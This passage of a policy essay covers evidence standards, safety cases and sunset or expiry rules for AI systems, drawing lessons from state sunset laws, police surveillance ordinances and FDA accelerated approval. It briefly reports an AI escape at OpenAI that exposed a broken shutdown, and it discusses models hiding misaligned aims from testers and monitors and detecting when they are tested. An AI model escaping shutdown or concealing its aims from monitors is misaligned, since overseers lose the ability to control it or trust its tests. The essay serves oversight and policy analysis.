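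Near misses are another substitute. Airlines study flights that almost collided because there are too few crashes to learn from, and the September escape at OpenAI was useful in the same way. It exposed a broken shutdown before it caused serious damage. A count of near misses is harder to interpret, because a company that improves its monitoring will find more of them even if they haven't become more common. The company can check whether they have by running the new monitor over its old records and comparing the old and new counts.

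A safety case combines such evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says frontier training runs should require structured safety documents, but describes full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability is hard to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure to a safety case. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) rests on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it occurred.

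The main value of this structure is that a critic can attack each claim separately. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has harmful aims nobody has noticed, and monitoring would miss the resulting harm 10% of the time. The risk then appears to be

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

But a model that can hide its aims from testers may also be good at hiding its actions from monitors. If monitoring would miss half the harm from such a model, the risk is 2.5%, five times as high. Anthropic lists the possibility that models detect testing more often than it believes. If so, good test results would be weaker evidence for several of its claims.

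A safety case is only as good as its evidence, and a company can write a persuasive one for a system it already wants to release. Stating beforehand what evidence would show the argument to be wrong would make this harder, as pre-registration does for a trial.

### Should governments act before the evidence is in?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures they impose early may turn out to be useless, but harm may occur while they wait for strong evidence.

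*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns against requiring too much proof before regulating AI. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own systems, so requiring evidence before regulation would reward them for not collecting it. The paper proposes 15 goals for regulation that would make more evidence available, such as registering models, requiring independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers.

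Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, are more optimistic about basing policy on evidence, but they also want policy to produce it. They recommend incentives for testing before release, monitoring of harm afterwards, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both would support laws like California's, whose main effect is to reveal what companies know.

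Measures that restrict what a model may do are more contentious, because an unproven one can burden many people. The 0.5% filter interferes with 50,000 harmless exchanges, including some with nurses asking about overdoses or students revising chemistry. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should put more effort into making society resilient to misuse, for example by strengthening computer security, and that restricting who may have powerful AI can concentrate power and leave everyone more vulnerable. Resilience also protects against models that have no safeguards.

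Trusting a filter can also increase total harm by leading a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Suppose the current model leads to two serious harms a year, and a stronger one would lead to 50 without a filter and five with it. The filter prevents 90% of the harm from the new model, but replacing the current model still raises the yearly total from two to five. The new model's benefits might justify its release, but the company should compare five harms with two, not with 50.

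Supporters of early action can answer that some decisions cannot wait for proof. Suppose a disaster costing $10 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a safeguard costs $20 million a year, including the inconvenience to users. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the safeguard is worth having if it cuts the risk by more than 20%. No trial could confirm a 20% reduction in something so rare. If novice trials, drills and outside attacks all suggest a much larger reduction, a government could reasonably require the safeguard without waiting for proof.

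This reasoning doesn't justify acting without evidence that is easy to get. A company could test how its AI system responds to suicidal users within weeks, and a regulator could ask to see the results before making any response compulsory. The case for acting first is strongest when the harm would be catastrophic and the safeguard is cheap and easy to reverse. It is stronger still if the rule requires evidence to be collected and perhaps expires on a set date.

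OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for agreed safeguards now and stronger rules as people learn from experience. The company has also backed Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. It now wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before building models beyond agreed levels of capability, starting with how well people can monitor a model. But according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves open both the first threshold and what a developer must do to pass. If developers set the pass mark after seeing their own results, they can choose one their models already meet.

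## When should permission to use a system expire?

Under a sunset rule, a programme ends unless its supporters do the work of getting it renewed. Without one, the programme continues until someone does the work of ending it. Ending it upsets the people who run it, and the taxpayers who would benefit may each gain too little to campaign for the change.

*Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) divides a sunset law into a deadline that forces a decision and a framework for reviewing past performance. Legislators can ignore a review if no decision depends on it, but if they face a deadline without a review, they have to decide without evidence. For example, the Phoenix council renewed the city's gunfire sensor contract without a rigorous evaluation.

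### Sunset reviews in the American states

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1981 (Daniels, *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, 1994). Texas adopted its law in 1977. Staff there evaluate an agency and publish recommendations, then a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public hears testimony and proposes changes. The agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. A closing agency has up to a year to finish its business (Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, *Sunset in Texas*, 2025).

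The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (equivalent to 7% of reviews) and merged or transferred another 54. Even when an agency closes, its work may continue. In 2025 the legislature ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass a bill to keep it, but moved the lottery to another department.

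*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collected 505 reviews from 11 states, mostly from the decade before. Legislatures ended 104 of the boards and laws under review, or 21%. But 79 of those were in Ohio, which reviews many small committees. Without Ohio, the rate was 11%. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended nothing in 48 reviews.

Daniels cites surveys showing that states' sunset reviews ended 271 bodies in the first six years but only 54 more by January 1989. By then the bodies that were easiest to close were gone, and about a third of the states with sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. Most of the states that did so had part-time legislators with too few staff for serious reviews. Closures did not always make government smaller, since Florida ended 90 agencies but created 104.

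The economist Ryan Quandt describes a similar pattern in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. Early reviews cleared a backlog of low-value agencies, and later ones became routine as agencies learned to survive them. His study with Tanner Jones also links sunset laws to a 27% rise in income per person within ten years. That is far too large to be a believable effect of closing minor boards, and the estimate shrinks when the researchers exclude poorly matched states. Baugus and Bose cite another study that found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

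A low rate of closure doesn't prove that reviews fail. Most agencies may deserve to continue, and others may improve because they fear closure. Texas has turned about 80% of its commission's recommendations into law since 2001. In Oregon, a deadline and evidence worked well together. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How States Can Set Effective Sunset Dates for Tax Incentives* (2020) recounts that legislators there received a study of 18 expiring tax credits in 2011. They let some little-used credits lapse and redesigned others. They expected the changes to one of these, a renewable energy credit, to save $20 million over two years.

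### Surveillance ordinances

Some American cities apply a similar idea to police technology. Under a typical surveillance ordinance, the council must approve a technology before the police use it. The city then reports on it every year, and the council decides whether the police may keep using it. In Berkeley, California, the city manager must submit the report each November, and the city must consider costs and effects on civil liberties, according to the city's *Annual Surveillance Technology Report* (2025).

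In San Diego, the yearly review changed little. In December 2025, the council voted 5–3 to keep all 54 of the police department's surveillance technologies, according to Tamrat, a reporter for the local newspaper Voice & Viewpoint. The police report stated that nobody had gained unauthorised access to data from the licence plate readers, but outside agencies had done so nearly 13,000 times around the start of 2024. The city's privacy board had advised the council to stop using the readers because of this omission, but a council committee unanimously disregarded the advice. The council added only two conditions, including weekly instead of quarterly audits of the readers.

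San Diego's police credited the readers with helping in more than 600 investigations and 420 arrests. These figures measure police activity, and they don't show how many of the cases the police would have solved without the readers. Voting on 54 technologies together also made it harder to judge each one on its merits.

A disclosure did change the decision in Mountain View, another Californian city. In January 2026 the police chief revealed that unauthorised agencies had been searching the city's licence-plate data for more than a year, according to San José Spotlight (2026). The cameras were turned off on 2 February, and the council unanimously ended the contract on 24 February (City of Mountain View, *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety*, 2026). The argument was about privacy and trust, not whether the cameras reduced crime. The camera programme was still a pilot, which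 probably made it easier to drop.

Refusing to renew a contract does not always end a system's use. In May 2025, Denver's city council voted 12–0 against extending a contract for license plate readers, after the mayor's office had withdrawn its support for the proposal. But the office planned to extend the existing pilot and keep using the software, according to Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* (2025). A sunset rule should therefore end permission to use a system, not just permission to spend more on it.

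### Accelerated approval of drugs

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis. It allows a company to sell a drug before anyone knows whether the drug helps patients live longer or feel better. FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance document, sets out the process:

1. The company shows that the drug improves a surrogate outcome, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The disease must be serious, and the drug must offer something that existing treatments do not.
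2. By the date of approval, the FDA sets conditions for a confirmatory trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date.
3. While the trial runs, the drug's label must explain that the benefit is uncertain, and the company reports its progress about every six months.
4. If the trial confirms the benefit, the drug gets full approval. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA may withdraw approval through a faster procedure than usual. The company can appeal first.

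The lung cancer drug Zepzelca went through this process. Because it shrank tumours, the FDA approved it in June 2020 for patients whose cancer had grown despite chemotherapy. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports the results of a confirmatory trial with 724 patients. Half of those who took Zepzelca alone lived at least 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those who had standard chemotherapy. Zepzelca caused fewer serious side effects, but the trial gave no sign that it prolonged life. The company announced the results in June 2026, six years after the drug was approved. The FDA withdrew approval for this use less than four months later, on 30 September.

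Many other trials have run late. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021 in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Of these, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had missed a planned completion date, in one case by nearly 12 years. From 2018 to 2021, public insurance programmes spent over $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials.

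Accelerated approval continues if nobody acts, so it is not a true sunset rule. A company with a doubtful drug can gain from a slow trial. Once doctors can prescribe the drug, patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it. Ordinary approvals that require further research can have the same problem. In 2021, the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, on condition that its maker run a safety study with 300 patients. By late 2025, the study had enrolled 21, according to *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026). Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug may have caused.

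Since Congress reformed accelerated approval in late 2022, the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval. This means the trial has begun enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date and is making progress towards it, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026). FDA data on cancer drugs suggest that an early start helps. Full approval took an average of 3 years when the trial was already running and 4.9 years when it began later, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*. Some of the difference may be because companies start trials sooner for drugs they believe in.

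Despite the delays, the process does confirm some drugs and remove others. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers 344 approvals up to December 2024, of which the FDA had confirmed 189 and withdrawn 45, or about one in five of those decided. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an estimate that early access gave 911,000 American cancer patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life, an average of about three and a half months. A similar argument could justify early use of an AI system that might save lives, if its evaluation is already running when the permission begins.

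### How much is an expiry date worth?

Suppose a public health insurer pays $10 million a year for an AI system that flags incorrect medical bills. The system has a 40% chance of saving $25 million a year more than staff would save without it, and a 60% chance of saving nothing extra. The expected saving is 0.4 × 25 = $10 million a year, which equals the system's cost. If the insurer renews automatically for five years, its expected gain is zero.

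Now suppose the insurer spends $1 million on an evaluation in the first year and renews only if the system passes. The first year still breaks even on average, apart from the cost of the evaluation. In each of the other four years, a useful system gains 25 − 10 = $15 million and a useless one no longer costs anything. If the evaluation never makes a mistake, the expected gain is

0.4 × (4 × 15) − 1 = $23 million

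Real evaluations make mistakes. With 80% power, a useful system has an 80% chance of passing. If a useless system has a 5% chance of passing and then wastes $40 million over four years, the expected gain is

0.4 × 0.8 × 60 − 0.6 × 0.05 × 40 − 1 = $17 million

A late result is worth much less. If the same evaluation reports at the end of the third year, only two years remain in which to use the answer, and the expected gain falls to

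0.4 × 0.8 × 30 − 0.6 × 0.05 × 20 − 1 = $8 million

The two-year delay costs $9 million, nine times as much as the evaluation itself.

The insurer could also choose a lower pass mark, because the conventional 5% threshold is slightly too strict for this decision. Suppose the evaluation's standard error, which measures how far its estimate typically falls from the truth, is about $10 million. The error rates above then correspond to a pass mark of about $16.5 million in estimated yearly savings. Ending a useful system loses $60 million and renewing a useless one loses $40 million, but useless systems are more common, so the two mistakes matter equally after weighting (0.4 × 60 = 0.6 × 40). The best pass mark is therefore halfway between zero and $25 million, at $12.5 million, which raises the expected gain to nearly $18 million.

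Automatic renewal is sometimes a better default than expiry. If the insurer already had good evidence and put the chance of success at 80%, automatic renewal would gain $50 million over five years. The evaluation with 80% power would gain $47 million, because it would end one useful system in five. With these costs and error rates, the two policies gain the same amount when the chance of success is about 74%.

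### What a sunset rule must settle in advance

*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) uses the term "conditional sunset" for an expiry date that depends on an evaluation. To write one, the insurer would have to settle at least eight things before it starts using the system.

| What to settle | A rule for the billing system |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Money saved on bills that an independent re-check confirms were wrong |
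| Threshold | At least $12.5 million a year more than in a randomly chosen comparison group |
| Date | Results after 10 months, and permission ends after 12 |
| Evaluator | The state auditor, with direct access to the payment records |
| Funding | $1 million set aside before the contract begins |
| Data to keep | Every score, the model version, what staff did and what the insurer finally paid |
| Exit plan | Staff keep the old method in working order, and all use of the system stops |
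| Inconclusive result | One six-month extension to finish the evaluation, then permission ends |

The outcome used to decide whether permission continues should be the intended benefit wherever possible. The cancer drug Zepzelca passed on the measure of tumour shrinkage but failed on survival. Similarly, a system that checks bills could flag thousands that turn out to be correct. The threshold for ending permission should also be based on results, unlike the stop rule in memorandum M-25-21, which is based on required practices.

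Deciding beforehand how to analyze the evidence prevents officials from finding a reason to approve afterwards. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* identified problems with three of the 24 drugs it reviewed. For two of them, the FDA had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. Two of the three drugs are now off the market.

An evaluation that runs as planned against a fixed pass mark always gives an answer, even if the answer is uncertain. It should therefore count as inconclusive only if it covered too few bills or lost too much data. A broader definition would allow endless extensions. If the vendor caused the problem, for example by withholding records, it should not get the extension.

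### Lobbying, investment and gamed measures

The people with the most to lose try to influence renewal decisions. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state stopped requiring a licence for an occupation, and courts forced some of those. They blame lobbying by licensed workers and the high cost of sunset reviews, which assess whether licensing should continue. Legislators sometimes ignored reviewers who recommended ending a licence. Colorado stopped licensing egg candlers, who check eggs against a light, after a review in 1994, but few candlers remained, and the wholesalers who employed them already had a financial reason to check eggs properly.

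The people who would benefit from ending a licence rarely take part in the decision. In reviews of proposals to regulate occupations, professional groups made at least 83% of the requests and consumer advocates made 4%, according to the Institute for Justice's *Too Many Licenses*. AI vendors have the same advantage over, for example, patients whose bills an insurer wrongly refuses to pay. An expiry date could make this worse by giving vendors a regular reason to lobby officials. Publishing the evaluation well before the vote would help. So would letting officials renew a system that failed the evaluation only if they vote publicly and explain why.

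Short permissions can also discourage investment. If a vendor must spend $12 million on installation and earns $4 million a year, it needs three years to recover the money. If it is offered only one year, it will raise its price or decline to bid. The buyer can pay for installation separately, or promise a longer term if the system passes. But conditional permission can also attract investment. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that accelerated approval lets small drug companies earn revenue sooner, which leads to some treatments that nobody would otherwise have developed. A vendor with a good product may prefer an early trial with a clear pass mark to years of waiting for permission.

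Gaming is harder to prevent, because a vendor that knows the measure will design its product to do well on it. Drug regulation shows that even a second test can rely on the same weak measure. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports on a study of 50 accelerated approvals for conditions other than cancer. The FDA had converted 19 to full approval, but 10 of those conversions still relied on surrogate measures. In seven cases, the confirmatory trial used the same measure as the original trial. Such a trial can confirm that the drug improves the surrogate, but not that patients are better off.

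For the billing system, the random comparison group would prevent the vendor from claiming credit for errors that staff would have caught, and the independent re-check would prevent it from counting correct bills as savings. But the vendor could still reach the target by concentrating on patients who are least likely to complain, so the auditor should also examine whose bills are refused.

### When the thing that expires is a safeguard

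AI safety measures need a different default for expiry from the systems they protect. If permission for an insurer's billing system lapses by mistake, the insurer loses some money, whereas a mistaken lapse of a filter against biological weapons makes the model more dangerous.

Suppose a disaster has an expected cost of $100 million a year, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year might halve it. Removing a safeguard that works loses 50 − 20 = $30 million a year, while keeping a useless one loses $20 million. If p is the chance that it works, keeping it is worthwhile when

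50p > 20, so p > 0.4

Permission to use billing software can expire unless an evaluation shows that the software works, because the evaluation has a good chance of detecting a real benefit. For a safeguard against a very rare disaster, a trial might have only a 10% chance of detecting a real benefit. If every such safeguard expired without statistically significant evidence of benefit, about nine out of ten of those that work would be removed.

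Automatic expiry suits some safety measures, because an emergency measure that burdens many people can easily become permanent without a deadline. Suppose a law makes adults show identity documents before using a chatbot, to protect teenagers. The law would burden millions of people, researchers could measure its effect on teenagers within a year or two, and legislators could restore it if harm increased after it expired. Congress similarly put expiry dates on a few provisions of the Patriot Act, which expanded government surveillance after the September 2001 attacks.

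For safeguards against catastrophic harm, a mandatory review that leaves the safeguard in place is safer than an automatic expiry date. But as with accelerated approval, nobody has to hurry if nothing changes while the review is late. Regulators could solve this by making the developer's permission to run the model, or to release a more capable one, lapse unless the developer showed by a set date that the safeguard still worked. If nobody acted, the risky activity would stop and the safeguard would remain. Shutting down a model that hospitals or businesses rely on would be a severe penalty, so the rule would need a wind-down period like the one Texas gives its agencies.

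Regulators could also let a developer remove a safeguard only if its replacement is nearly as good or better. The developer could show this with what medical researchers call a non-inferiority test. The developer states in advance how much worse the replacement may be, then collects enough data to rule out a drop larger than that margin. Suppose the current filter stops 95% of test attacks and the margin is 2 percentage points. If the new filter is in fact equally good, the developer needs about 1,900 attacks on each filter to have an 80% chance of showing that the new one is within the margin.

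Even if a replacement safeguard is allowed to perform only slightly worse than the one before it, protection can decline seriously. A filter that stops 93% of attacks instead of 95% lets through 40% more of them (7% instead of 5%). If the developer replaces the filter five times and each version is 2 points worse, the last one stops only 85% and lets through three times as many attacks as the original. Regulators can prevent this by comparing every replacement with the original standard, not with the previous version. The test also needs new kinds of attack, or a filter could pass by stopping attacks that real attackers no longer use. If a safeguard is found to have no effect, the developer should be able to remove it without a replacement, after a review that considers the chance that the finding is wrong.

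### When the model is gone before the review

A review due after 12 months is of little use if the vendor replaces the model after six. When RAND published its evaluation of Chicago's list of people at risk, a newer version had already replaced the one it studied. If each new version resets the deadline, a vendor could avoid review indefinitely by releasing one just before each review is due.

Permission should therefore apply to a use, such as flagging medical bills, rather than to a particular version. A new version would keep the old one's deadline. If the insurer keeps its comparison group throughout, the auditor can estimate the savings from each version. Some findings also remain useful after a version is replaced. If staff ignored most of the old version's flags because they had no time to check them, a more accurate version will probably not help much until the insurer hires more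 people.

Reviewers should recheck safeguards on the set date or when the model changes, whichever is earlier, because a monitor that catches one model's misbehaviour may miss another's. The developer should keep a copy of the old model until the review is finished, so that reviewers can run both models through the same tests. The developer can drop the old model's safeguards once nobody can use that model. If people have downloaded the model, the safeguards must stay, since the developer cannot take those copies back.
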